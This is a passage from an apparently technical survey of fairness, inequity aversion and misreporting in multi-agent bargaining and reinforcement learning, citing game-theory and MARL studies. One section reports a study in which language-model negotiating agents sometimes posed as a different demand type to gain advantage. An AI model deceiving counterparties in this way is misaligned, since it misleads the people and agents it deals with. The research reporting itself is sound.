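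Estimation errors distort the penalty even when they average out to zero. Suppose agent 2's estimate of agent 1's payoff at (2,2) is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. Agent 2 then computes a penalty of α_2 for being behind half the time and β_2 for being ahead the other half. Its penalty averages (α_2 + β_2)/2, though it should be zero because the payoffs are equal.

### What a false report can do

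Suppose a mediator computes the leximin point from the payoffs the agents report, and agent 2 reports honestly. If agent 1 reports half its true payoffs, the two coordinated outcomes appear as (1,2) and (2,1). The reported payoffs are equal at the midpoint, so the mediator chooses between the two outcomes with a fair coin. The true expected payoffs are then (3,1.5), which gives agent 1 one unit more than it would get by reporting honestly.

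If agent 1 reports a quarter of its payoffs, the outcomes (2,2) and (4,1) appear as (0.5,2) and (1,1). Leximin then selects the outcome where both choose B, because the worst-off agent appears to get 1 instead of 0.5, and agent 1 gets its favourite deal, (4,1). The misreport works because leximin depends on the units in which payoffs are measured, and agent 1 chooses the units for its own.

The same lie weakens agent 2's envy if agent 2 uses the reported payoffs in its own utility. If agent 1 halves its reported payoff, agent 2 sees a gap of 1 at (4,1) instead of 3, and refuses only if α_2 exceeds 1, compared with 1/3 under honest reports. If agent 1 reports a quarter of its payoff, agent 2 sees no gap and never refuses.

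Agent 2 can respond by shrinking its own report, since only the ratio between the two scales matters. If both report a quarter, the mediator returns to (2,2). But each then has a reason to shrink its report further, and the reports no longer carry information about the scale.

Scale-invariant references such as the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky points remove this incentive because they select the same deal whatever units an agent reports in. An agent can still gain from other lies, as the true payoffs in this table show.

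| Agent 1's report | Leximin | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| All payoffs halved | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| No deal is worth 2 instead of 0 | (3.33, 1.33) | (4, 1) | (3.33, 1.33) |
| Both choosing S is worth 1 instead of 2 | (2.5, 1.75) | (3.67, 1.17) | (3.2, 1.4) |

In the third row, agent 1 lies about the disagreement point. This changes the point from which its gains are measured, and rescaling cannot undo that. Agent 2 can likewise move the Nash point to (2,2) by claiming that it would get 1 without a deal. If agent 1 claims 3 and agent 2 claims 1.6, no feasible deal satisfies both claims, so the mediator has nothing to recommend.

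In the last row, agent 1 lies about the shape of its preferences, meaning how one deal compares with another. A bargaining rule has to respond to this information, so it cannot ignore such a lie. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) describes the corresponding tactic for an egalitarian rule that divides several goods. An agent understates the value of what it gets and overstates the value of what it concedes. In one example, an agent that values a good at 3 gets all of it by reporting 2.5.

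Attitudes to risk are part of this shape too. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, recalls that when two agents use the Nash solution to divide a single good, each does best by reporting the least risk-averse utility it can, whatever the other reports. In the earlier tariff example, the risk-averse candidate country could raise the tariff from 1/3 to 1/2 by claiming to be indifferent to risk.

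Goel and Krishnaswamy cite several restricted settings in which agents find each outcome either acceptable or unacceptable and leximin gives them no reason to lie. Adding a disagreement point can restore the incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) shows that, with such preferences, the Nash solution amounts to leximin on gains over the disagreement point, and that agents can profit by misreporting.

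Honest payoff reports are hard to obtain for general preferences. Armstrong (2013), in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, argues that under a few further assumptions, liars can exploit any efficient bargaining system in some situations, even one with a disagreement point. *Lying in negotiations: a maximally bad problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the only rules immune to lying are variants of picking one party at random to decide. In the running example, such a rule gives (4,1) or (2,2) with equal probability, which happens to be efficient on average. In general, it wastes possible gains because the chosen party does not look for a compromise.

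However, a commenter on another LessWrong post, *In the Pareto World Liars Prosper*, points out that a liar must know the other party's utility function and the available options. If agent 1 overestimates the best deal it could get and claims an outside option of 5, it gets no deal.

### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

An observer who distrusts reports can watch what the agents choose, but choices depend on both payoffs and fairness weights. If agent 1 chooses (2,2) over B, it may value B at 4 and have a guilt weight above 2/3, or it may be selfish and value B at less than 2. Similarly, agent 2 may refuse B out of envy or because it would rather stay home than attend that concert.

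Changing the partner can distinguish these explanations. Suppose agent 1's new partner gets 2 from either concert. If agent 1 values B at 4 and has β_1 = 0.8, its utility from B is 1.6 with the old partner and 2.4 with the new one, so it switches from S to B. A selfish agent 1 that dislikes B keeps choosing S.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study games with many steps in which each agent maximises its own reward plus an altruism weight times the average reward of the others. They prove that even an observer who knows these weights cannot determine the rewards from one group's behaviour, because different rewards can make the same long-term plan optimal.

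An observer who sees every agent in two groups can resolve nearly all of the ambiguity, recovering the altruism weights exactly and the rewards up to a constant, if and only if the two sets of partners change the consequences of the agent's actions in sufficiently different ways. Villin and Dimitrakakis state this as a condition on the rank of a matrix of transition probabilities. Having one more agent than the game has places is enough to form the groups.

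They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work at a time. One values delivering meals, another values cooking and the third values both, and all are selfish or slightly hostile to their partner. The inference method received 1,000 recorded runs, either all from one pair or spread over all three pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, the error was:

| Data | Altruism weight | Own rewards |
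|---|---|---|
| One pair of chefs | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimates to build an artificial partner with an adjustable altruism weight. When the rewards came instead from an earlier inference method that used only one pair, raising this weight did not help the human-like chef and sometimes hurt it, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of the chef's rewards.

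Applying this to envy and guilt would take more work. The model gives altruism the same weight whether an agent is ahead or behind, whereas a Fehr-Schmidt agent wants the other to have less when it is behind and more when it is ahead. The proof also assumes that the agents already know each other's rewards. It gets a common scale by assuming that all agents make mistakes equally readily, so an agent that chooses more consistently counts as having more at stake. The model also does not allow for the possibility that a counterpart that knows someone is watching could act to create a false impression.

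### Visible resources and audited reports

An agent can compare resources that everyone can see, such as money, bandwidth or processing time, instead of payoffs. This makes false reports harder, but agents with equal resources may still get different payoffs.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. It then applies this model to another agent's observations and actions and uses the result in its fairness term. If all agents value the same events equally, the prediction approximates the other agent's actual reward. Otherwise, it estimates the reward the observer would have received in the other's place.

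In the running example, this would cause the first error in the table of errors. Agent 1 would judge that B is worth 4 to both agents, since both attend Agent 1's favorite concert, and would feel no guilt about choosing B.

Mohamed and colleagues tested different valuations in Clean Up, a simulated game in which agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. Two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 and the others at 1. The high-value agents ate about as many apples as the rest, so they ended with about twice the return, even when agents had access to the others' true rewards. Dividing by value requires accurate payoffs, but having them does not guarantee it.

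Restricting each agent's view to part of the map caused a different failure, the collapse of cooperation among the inequity-averse agents. These agents had been counting a forecast of each agent's future reward as well as its current reward, so that one that had just cleaned the river would not look poor when apples were about to grow. Their estimates of current rewards were as accurate as before, but the forecasts now came from views of different places and showed gaps between agents that did not exist.

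An auditor can check the reports where payoffs leave a record. Suppose the auditor examines one deal in ten and fines agent 1 for a false report but lets the deal stand. Reporting only a quarter of its payoffs gains agent 1 two units, so the fine has to exceed 20 units to deter it. That is five times the most agent 1 can get from any deal, and a small company might not be able to pay it.

Revenue and costs are relatively easy to audit. The disagreement point is harder because it depends on what would have happened without the deal, although a written offer from another partner can support a party's claim about it. Financial records don't show how much a party dislikes risk or a particular kind of deal. A designer who relies on audits should therefore define payoffs by recorded quantities from the start, and accept that the agent will be fair only in those terms.

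### A mechanism for the leximin point

A mechanism is a set of rules under which the players' choices lead to the intended outcome. Goel and Krishnaswamy constructed one for leximin. The designer does not need to know the players' preferences, but the players must know each other's. The designer must also be able to run lotteries and impose the disagreement outcome.

The mechanism measures each player's payoff as a fraction of its best attainable gain, so 0 means no deal and 1 means the player's favourite outcome. It works as follows:

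1. Each player in turn proposes an outcome.
2. The designer arranges the proposals as in a tennis draw, but play starts at the final. The players first choose which half of the draw to keep, then which half of that half, until one proposal remains.
3. To make each choice, every player in turn names the half it prefers and bids a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each player. These are the payoffs it promises.
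4. The bid that ranks highest under leximin wins, and the winner's preferred half becomes the candidate. The other players accept or reject it one at a time, starting with the one to whom the bid promises least.
5. A player whose promised number is below 1 can reject the candidate and propose any outcome it likes. If the others approve, the designer carries it out with a probability equal to the promised number, and otherwise imposes disagreement. If anyone objects, there is no deal.
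6. A player whose promised number is 1 can reject the candidate and remove the winner from this choice. The remaining players then repeat it.
7. If everyone accepts, the players move on to the half they have chosen.

The bids work because a high promise helps a player win but gives the others a stronger threat. Suppose two players divide a sum of 1 and must choose between (0.5,0.5) and (0.7,0.3). Player 2 supports the equal split and bids 0.5 for player 1 and 1 for itself. To outbid this, player 1 has to promise player 2 more than 0.5. But player 2 would get only 0.3 by accepting (0.7,0.3), so it would reject that split and demand the whole sum. This gives player 2 more than 0.5 on average and leaves player 1 with nothing. Player 1 therefore does better by letting the equal split win.

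Goel and Krishnaswamy prove that the leximin solution wins every such contest. For any rival outcome, they compare the payoffs that players who prefer the rival get from the leximin solution with the payoffs that players who prefer the leximin solution get from the rival. The first set of payoffs always ranks higher under leximin. A player can therefore secure at least its leximin payoff by proposing the leximin solution. No other feasible outcome gives every player that much, so the leximin solution is the only subgame perfect outcome.

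The mechanism uses fractions of best gains, so its target in the running example would be the Kalai-Smorodinsky point, (3,1.5). With only two agents, a designer can use an older, simpler mechanism by Hervé Moulin, which has one round of simultaneous bids followed by decisions to accept or reject.

Neither guarantee covers the running example, because both proofs assume that each player's favourite outcome leaves the others with nothing, and agent 1's favourite, (4,1), gives agent 2 half of its best gain. This assumption is why the winner loses so much from a rejection. Goel and Krishnaswamy leave open whether any mechanism works without it and suspect that none does.

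Their mechanism also does not stop groups of players from colluding. It applies leximin to whatever the players maximise, so if their utilities U_i already include fairness terms, the result need not be the leximin division of the payoffs v_i.

### The limit on trade under private information

The mechanism hides payoffs from the designer but not from the players. When the players' payoffs are hidden from each other, a stronger limit applies. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller and one buyer of a single object, each of whom privately knows what it is worth to them. If either might turn out to value it more, no mechanism can meet all four of these conditions:

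- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Each does best by reporting its value honestly when the other does.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.
- Nobody outside the deal subsidises it.

Garratt and Pycia explain in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that getting both parties to report their values honestly requires paying each for its private information, and that the gains from trade cannot cover both payments. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so that efficient trade produces an average gain of 1/6. A buyer can claim a slightly lower value in the hope of a lower price, so a mechanism that elicits honest reports must leave the buyer a gain that grows with its true value. This gain averages 1/6, and the seller needs another 1/6 for the same reason. The two payments total 1/3, twice the average gain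 from trade.

A fixed price avoids the need for payments. If the price is 0.5, both sides can honestly say whether they want to trade. But a buyer with a value of 0.4 and a seller with a value of 0.1 miss a worthwhile deal, and the average gain falls from 1/6 to 1/8. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, use a weaker kind of efficiency that counts only trades both parties want at the given price. They show that even this is impossible when the parties trade several units or several types of goods.

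The theorem assumes quasi-linear preferences, under which an extra unit of money always adds the same amount to a party's utility. Garratt and Pycia show that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are sufficiently risk-averse or their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. An inequity-averse utility also falls outside the theorem, because it depends on the other party's gain. Inequity-averse agents may still be unable to trade efficiently, though, and each would still need to know the other's private value to compute its own penalty.

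### Bargaining with private information

An ultimatum game in which the responder doesn't know the size of the pie shows how hidden payoffs weaken envy. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be 10 or 20 and the responder has an envy weight of 1. If it knew the size, it would require at least 3.33 from the small pie and 6.67 from the large one. If both kinds of proposer make the same offer, the responder learns nothing about the size, and the least it accepts is 5. A proposer with 20 can therefore offer 5, which would be an equal split of 10, and keep three quarters of the pie. A proposer with 10 has to offer more than it would if the responder could see the pie.

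*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reviews experiments in which people bargain with private information. Davis and Hyndman found high agreement rates and little delay, and Camerer and colleagues found that the text of unstructured messages helps predict the outcome. Private information therefore need not cause frequent breakdowns when people can talk.

Liang and Xu's study covers 9,840 negotiations between agents built on large language models. A seller who can produce goods at 30 per unit negotiates with a buyer who can resell them at 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The two agents alternate offers of a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Both know how much each side loses from delay.

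The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party acts optimally given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's offers. Liang and Xu gave the agents the payoff formulas but not the equilibrium strategy. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of itself.

| Measure | Language-model agents | Benchmark |
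|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the largest possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share after counting the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The buyers used their private information to some extent. By Liang and Xu's classification of the agents' reasoning, buyers with low demand signalled this in 64.7 per cent of turns on average, compared with 21.9 per cent for buyers with high demand. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8 per cent of turns. They did so least when they stood to lose most from delay, although the equilibrium predicts the opposite.

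A high-demand buyer that poses as a low-demand one must also order less, so lying has a cost here. With the study's numbers, the surplus is about 2,160 when demand is high and 960 when it is low. If the parties always split the apparent surplus equally, an honest high-demand buyer earns about 1,080, while one that poses as low-demand and orders 40 units earns about 720. If buyers get just 13 per cent of the surplus, the honest buyer earns about 280 and the lying one about 360. An equal-split reference can therefore discourage lying when a false report also shrinks the deal, unlike in the running example, where agent 1 loses nothing by halving its report.

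The agents' agreements were more equal than the benchmark. Buyers got 40.2 per cent of the surplus when they were the impatient party, compared with a benchmark of about 13 per cent, and 70.9 per cent when the seller was impatient, compared with about 91 per cent. But this is weak evidence of a concern for fairness, since Liang and Xu did not give the agents a fairness term and the division varied widely by provider. Buyers averaged 40 per cent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

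Some agents also failed to work out their own payoffs. The weakest model from each provider accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and none for the strongest. In most of these cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weaker models and expect the exact rates to change as providers update their systems. An inequity-averse agent should run the same check before it calculates fairness, because an error in its own payoff changes both its gain and its inequity penalty.

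## Training agents with a fairness term

An agent with accurate payoffs can compute its utility, but that is not enough to work out how to act in a long interaction with many possible moves. Engineers often rely on training for this. The designer then controls only the reward, and the agent's behaviour depends on what it learns.

### Reinforcement learning with several agents

A reinforcement learning agent improves by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely.

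The agent tries to maximise its return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from it under the current policies. Actor-critic methods learn a policy and an estimate of these values together, and make an action more likely when it leads to a higher return than estimated.

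With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game, in which all the agents' actions together determine the next state and each agent's reward. The same action can have different consequences as the other agents learn, so each agent's environment keeps changing.

Suppose the agents play the running example repeatedly, with discount factor γ = 0.95. Each agent's reward from the environment is its payoff v_i, so if both always choose B, agent 1's return is 80 and agent 2's is 20. To make an agent inequity-averse, the designer trains it on a utility instead, either by subtracting a penalty from each reward or by changing how the returns enter its objective.

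### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares payoffs from a single decision. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended it to Markov games, where different agents may receive their rewards at different steps. If two agents take turns receiving a reward of 1, their long-run totals are equal, but comparing their rewards at each step always puts one of them ahead by 1.

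Hughes and colleagues therefore compare traces, which are fading memories of each agent's rewards:

e_t = γλ e_(t−1) + r_t

The parameters λ and γ together set how fast the memory fades. At each step, the agent's utility is its current reward minus the usual envy and guilt terms, computed from traces instead of payoffs. Each agent also observes everyone's traces.

Smoothing shrinks the penalty in the alternating case but does not remove it. Once the traces settle, the agent that has just received its reward has a trace of 1/(1 − g²), where g = γλ, and the other has g/(1 − g²). The difference is 1/(1 + g), which shrinks as memory lengthens (g approaches 1) but stays above one half. With g = 0.95, the traces are about 10.26 and 9.74, a gap of 0.51.

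Whether this matters depends on the weights. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, an agent loses 2.56 to envy when the other agent receives the reward and 0.03 to guilt when it receives the reward itself. Over two steps it gains 1 and loses 2.59, so it would be better off if neither agent received a reward.

The same thing happens if the agents in the running example alternate between B and S, which gives them (3,1.5) on average without a lottery. With that point as the reference in the proportional formula, agent 2's penalty without smoothing alternates between α_2 and β_2. Traces with g = 0.95 only reduce these values to 0.51α_2 and 0.51β_2, even though the long-run division is exactly the reference.

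Traces have the opposite effect on gaps that last. If one agent receives 1 at every step and the other receives nothing, the trace gap grows to 1/(1 − g), which is 20 when g = 0.95. In the repeated running example with equal payoffs as the reference, always choosing B produces a trace gap of 60 instead of 3. Agent 1 then prefers that both always choose S once β_1 exceeds about 0.033, compared with 2/3 in the one-shot game. Agent 2 prefers no deal to B once α_2 exceeds about 0.017, compared with 1/3. A designer therefore has to multiply a weight from the one-shot formula by 1 − γλ to get the same effect on a steady gap.

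*Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) instead compares agents' average rewards since the start. In the alternating case, these averages differ by at most 1/t after t steps, so the gap shrinks toward zero. But after 1,000 steps, a single reward of 1 moves an agent's average by only about a thousandth, so the agent gets almost no immediate signal about its latest action.

### Guilt and envy in Cleanup and Harvest

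Hughes and colleagues tested their method on two simulated games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 each. In both games, an agent can gain immediately by doing something that harms the group later.

Cleanup is the river-cleaning game that Mohamed and colleagues also used. Waste builds up in the river, and each game starts with too much for apples to grow. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5 per cent with at least three apples close by, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none, so greedy picking can permanently strip an area. In both games an agent can fine another, which reduces the sender's reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

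The agents learned independently with an actor-critic method. Hughes and colleagues searched over weights and got their strongest results at α = 5 and β = 0.05. If γλ were 0.95, these weights would have the same effect on a lasting reward gap as one-shot weights of 100 and 1.

| Agents' preferences | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt, in all five agents | Much better than selfish agents, with two agents doing most of the cleaning | Slightly better |
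| Envy | No improvement | Much better, even with one envious agent |

Guilt works in Cleanup because an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the others. In Harvest, the gap between agents depends on the constantly changing layout of apples, so guilt is a noisy signal of when to hold back. Envy works in Harvest because envious agents fine those who pick too much as they do it. In Cleanup, fining someone does not make cleaning more attractive.

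The fines destroyed a large part of what the Harvest agents collected. This is unsurprising, because in the two-agent formula with α = 5 and no guilt, an agent immediately raises its own utility by paying 1 to fine the other 50 if the other leads by more than 0.2.

Hughes and colleagues also found that the fairness term no longer helped when they delayed guilt in Cleanup or envy in Harvest. They conclude that the term helps agents learn by immediately penalising actions whose real harm comes later. A larger harvest is therefore evidence that the agents learned to cooperate, but not that they divided the apples as their utilities would favour.

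A short calculation in the paper helps explain why guilt has to be common. Suppose selfish behaviour yields a short-run reward of d, cooperation yields c, and a fraction x of a large group cooperates. A selfish agent's reward exceeds the group average by (d − c)x, so with guilt weight β it does worse than a cooperator only if βx exceeds 1. This requires an effective weight above 1, which is more than Fehr and Schmidt allow, though traces can produce one by amplifying a lasting gap. It also requires enough agents to be cooperating already, which means more than half the group if the effective weight is 2.

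Hughes and colleagues list three limits of their method. Selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so every agent in the group needed the guilt term. The penalty depends on outcomes, not predictions, so luck can mislead the agents. Finally, the designer has to choose the mix of envious and guilty agents, and this choice is particularly important in asymmetric games such as the running example.

### Fairness in each agent's own objective

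*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the backward-looking traces with returns from the current step onward. The paper appeared in July 2026, although its header names a 2022 conference. For two agents with positive returns R_i and R_j, the Altruistic and Fairness Preference (AFP) utility is

U_i = (s·R_i^ρ + (1 − s)·R_j^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The coefficient s sets how selfish the agent is. When ρ = 1, the formula is a weighted sum of the two returns, and as ρ falls, the result moves toward the smaller one. Each agent has its own utility, but training an agent also requires the other agent's rewards.

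The formula handles alternating rewards better than traces do. With γ = 0.95, the two returns differ by only 5 per cent, and because the formula depends on their ratio, the loss is negligible. But unlike traces, it ignores past rewards, so an agent that has already collected far more than its partner loses nothing as long as their future returns are equal.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents trained in a version of Cleanup where cleaning failed half the time. Each objective had ten runs. In the table, an equality score of 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent got all the reward.

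| Training objective | Total reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFP utility | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 |
| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, after Hughes and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 |

In the ordinary version of Cleanup, both AFP agents cleaned in six runs out of ten. In Harvest, AFP pairs collected 0.72 per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs and 0.43 for inequity-averse ones. But the Harvest comparison used the same random seed for every method. It also used two agents instead of five, so it does not contradict the earlier finding about envy. According to the paper, AFP agents tend not to punish free riders.

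For Cleanup, the designers chose s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, so each agent gave the other's return more weight than its own. In the running example, this reverses the conflict without resolving it. Agent 1 now prefers S, because its utility is 2 at (2,2) and 1.58 at (4,1), while agent 2 prefers B, because its utility is 2.74 at (4,1) and 2 at (2,2).

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, object that reward shaping encourages fairness at each moment and neglects the whole course of the game. Their agents instead maximise

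log V_i + a · Σ log V_j

where V_i is agent i's expected return, the sum runs over the other agents and a is an altruism weight between 0 and 1. All returns must be positive, since the logarithm is otherwise undefined, and each agent needs an estimate of the others' returns.

In the running example with shared lotteries, agent 1's favourite point on the frontier has v_1 = 6/(1 + a), capped at 4. Agent 2's has v_1 = 6a/(1 + a), but never below 2. At a = 0.5 the agents still prefer opposite ends of the frontier. At a = 0.8 agent 1 prefers v_1 = 3.33 and agent 2 prefers v_1 = 2.67. They agree only at a = 1, where they have the same objective and both prefer the Nash solution (3, 1.5).

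Xu and colleagues also work out how much altruism is needed to make mutual cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players get 3 when they cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 1, the threshold is log(5/3)/log 3, or about 0.46.

Jiang and Lu give each agent a reward of

(ū/c)/(ε + |u_i/ū − 1|)

where u_i is the agent's average payoff so far, ū is the group's average, c is the largest reward available in a step and ε is a small constant, 0.1 in their experiments. The numerator encourages the group to use its resources, and the denominator penalises being above or below the average by the same amount. An agent only has to know the average, which it can estimate by exchanging numbers with its neighbours. In the running example with c = 4, both agents get 5 at (2,2) and only 0.89 at (4,1), so they agree on S.

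### One objective for the whole group

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train all agents on the same objective, which adds up a transformed version of each agent's expected return. The paper calls the fairness parameter α, but κ avoids confusion with envy. The transformation is V^(1 − κ)/(1 − κ), or log V when κ = 1. Apart from a small constant that keeps the returns positive, the objective selects these points in the running example if the agents can use joint lotteries:

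| κ | Selected payoffs | Corresponding rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | Largest sum |
| 0.5 | (4, 1) | |
| 1 | (3, 1.5) | Nash |
| 1.5 | (2.65, 1.67) | |
| Very large | Close to (2, 2) | Largest minimum |

During training, the method takes each agent's estimated gain from an action and divides it by that agent's expected return raised to the power κ. With expected returns of (4,1) and κ = 1, a gain for agent 2 counts four times as much as an equal gain for agent 1. The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, each accounting for the earlier updates.

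Xu and colleagues prove that the exact version of this procedure never lowers the group objective and that its policies approach Nash equilibria of that objective. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and bounded and that agents observe the full state.

The experiments in Cleanup and Harvest compared κ = 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values generally gave more equal rewards, except that one of the two algorithms had sharp drops during training in Cleanup at κ = 1.5. In Harvest, the fair algorithms seemed to collect slightly more apples than versions that maximised the sum. But the method from the altruism paper with a = 1, which has no such guarantee, matched the better of the two new algorithms in Harvest and seemed to do better than both in Cleanup. The shaded bands in the plots show variation within a moving window of training, not between repeated runs, so small differences are weak evidence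 that one method is better.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) uses a single learner that receives a separate reward for each user. Its generalised Gini welfare function sorts the users' returns from smallest to largest and adds them up with decreasing weights. In the running example, with weight ω on the smaller payoff and 1 − ω on the larger, (2,2) beats (4,1) if ω exceeds 2/3, which is also agent 1's guilt threshold. Like guilt, the function is linear along the frontier and never favours a point in the middle.

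Siddique and colleagues show that policies can be fairer if they randomise or track what each user has already received. In Bach or Stravinsky, a learner that always picks the same concert favours one user. Tossing a coin makes the users' expected payoffs equal, and remembering whose turn it is does the same without relying on chance.

Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, train a set of policies from which a decision-maker picks afterwards, so they don't have to choose weights in advance. To compare two allocations, they sort each from smallest to largest and take running totals. The allocation (8,0) gives totals of 0 and 8, while (5,3) gives 3 and 8, so (5,3) dominates. They report that the method outperforms common alternatives in planning transport networks for Xi'an and Amsterdam,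 particularly with many objectives.

This criterion does not narrow the choice in the running example. The running totals are 2 and 4 at (2,2), 1.5 and 4.5 at (3,1.5), and 1 and 5 at (4,1), so no point on the frontier dominates another. A further parameter relaxes the criterion, which can only leave more policies to choose from.

A mediator can also pursue a group objective while the agents stay selfish. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies games in which one agent moves first and the others respond. A mediator learns to pick the leader at each step to maximise the smallest return among the agents. In ordinary Bach or Stravinsky, whoever leads gets its favourite concert, so the mediator alternates the leader. In the running example, it would always let agent 2 lead, and both agents would choose S.

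Simply alternating leaders does not always make them behave fairly. A leader in the last step of a game has no future favours to lose, and this can remove the incentive to lead fairly in earlier steps too. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator see each agent's past rewards, so that it can give leadership back to agents that led fairly. This requires the agents to accept a central party that sees all their rewards and decides who moves first.

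Shared objectives suit agents that have one owner, or whose owners have already agreed on a welfare function. Two companies bargaining with each other would have to agree on that function before training, and it is much of what they disagree about. Each company can add a fairness term to its own agent's reward without such an agreement, though it still needs information about the other side's payoffs.

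### References that move during training

A designer who knows the feasible payoffs can compute the reference point once and hold it fixed. In a complicated environment, the feasible payoffs may be unknown, and the designer may be tempted to compute the reference point from the agents' current payoffs instead.

In the running example, a reference point computed from recent payoffs can move with the behaviour it is meant to correct. Suppose r is the average of those payoffs. While both agents choose at random, r is (1.5,0.75), and the proportional formula treats a ratio of two to one as fair. If they drift toward B, r approaches (4,1) and the penalty at (4,1) vanishes. A Kalai-Smorodinsky reference based on the best gains so far has a different problem, because it jumps from (2,2) to (3,1.5) when the agents first coordinate on B.

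Jiang and Lu argue that a moving average makes learning harder, because other agents' behaviour can change the average and an agent may then need to act differently in the same state. They add a controller that switches among several policies, one of which pursues only the environment's reward. In a task where four agents share one resource, the agents used the resource 90 per cent of the time with the controller and 57 per cent without it. This difference is consistent with the argument but cannot be attributed to the moving average alone, since the controller also separates earning reward from sharing.

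Xu and colleagues raise a related objection to rewards that depend on history, such as those based on traces, because the same action in the same state can bring different penalties. Letting the agents observe the traces, as Hughes and colleagues did, largely solves this problem. But it does not account for changes in the other agents' policies, so an agent may learn to respond to gaps that its partners no longer create.

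### Stopping at a local solution

Training can also settle on a division that both agents like less than another available one. In the earlier simultaneous game with β_1 = 0.8 and a selfish agent 2, (4,1) remains an equilibrium although both agents prefer (2,2). Agent 1 does better with B if it expects agent 2 to choose B with probability above 5/9, and agent 2 does better with B if it expects agent 1 to choose B with probability above 2/3. If both start out choosing B 70 per cent of the time, learning moves them toward (4,1). Without guilt, agent 1's threshold would be only 1/3, so guilt makes (4,1) harder to reach, but agents that start near it still end up there.

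Agents with a shared objective can get stuck at the same outcome. Suppose both agents maximise the smaller of their two payoffs and currently choose B, which makes that payoff 1. If either agent switched alone, the smaller payoff would fall to zero, so an algorithm that converges to a Nash equilibrium may stop at B, even though the smaller payoff would be 2 if both chose S.

The AFP experiments appear to include a case of this. In seven of the ten Cleanup runs with inequity-averse agents, one agent cleaned and the other free-rode. In two other runs with the same utility, both agents cleaned, so training could produce cooperation. Repeating the training from different starting points is the simplest way to find such variation.

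Objectives that depend only on the worst-off agent may also provide no learning signal. Jiang and Lu simulated ten agents that hunt ghosts and grow larger and faster with each catch. Agents trained to maximise the smallest return caught 18 ghosts between them, compared with 84 for agents that moved at random. The smallest return was almost always close to zero, so the agents could not learn from it which actions would help. Xu and colleagues describe a milder form of the same problem. For κ above 1, the objective depends mostly on the worst learner, and if that agent stops exploring, training becomes unstable for all the agents.

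### Closing the gap by destroying payoff

Hughes and colleagues tested for levelling down in a game with two agents in separate rooms, one of which held twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained nothing, while selfish agents did not press it.

The same tendency may explain part of what Jiang and Lu found when they trained inequity-averse agents to share one resource. Only one agent can use the resource at a time, and an equal share of full use would be 0.25 per step.

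| Training objective | Resource in use | Worst-off agent's payoff per step | Best-off agent's payoff per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 96% | 0 | 0.88 |
| Inequity aversion | 72% | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Smallest return | 47% | 0.07 | 0.16 |
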